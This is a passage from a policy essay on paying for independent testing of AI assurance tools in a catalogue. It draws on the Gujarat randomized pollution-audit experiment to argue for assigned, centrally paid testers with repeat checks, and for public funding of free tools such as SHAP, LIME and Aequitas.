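Testing every tool in the catalogue properly is impractical. If a reviewer needs two days to read the research on a tool and write an honest entry, one person would take about eight years to cover more than 900 tools. If testing a tool thoroughly takes 20 days, testing all of them would take one person more than 80 years. But testing the 20 most widely used tools would take only 400 days. Repeating those tests every year would cost £320,000 a year at £800 a day, and the British fund's £11 million could pay for that for more than three decades.

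Vendors are the obvious people to charge for testing, because they gain from being listed. But if they also choose the tester, they will prefer a lenient one, as online shops can when they choose the firms that scan them for the payment card industry. The allegations against Delve describe what the worst version of this might look like.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for a way around this. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that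 a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

A catalogue host could do the same by charging each commercial vendor a fee, assigning the tester and repeating some of the tests. Software should be easier to retest than a chimney, because a second tester can run the same version on the same data. Agreeing on what counts as a failure would be harder, because fairness has no legal limit comparable to the milligram limits on chimney emissions.

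Fees can't cover every test. SHAP, LIME and Aequitas are free, and charging their makers might lead them to leave the catalogue while people kept using the tools. Governments would have to pay to test these tools, perhaps with help from insurers and large buyers. techUK says both groups increasingly want evidence of AI assurance, and sharing the cost of one good test would be cheaper than each commissioning its own.
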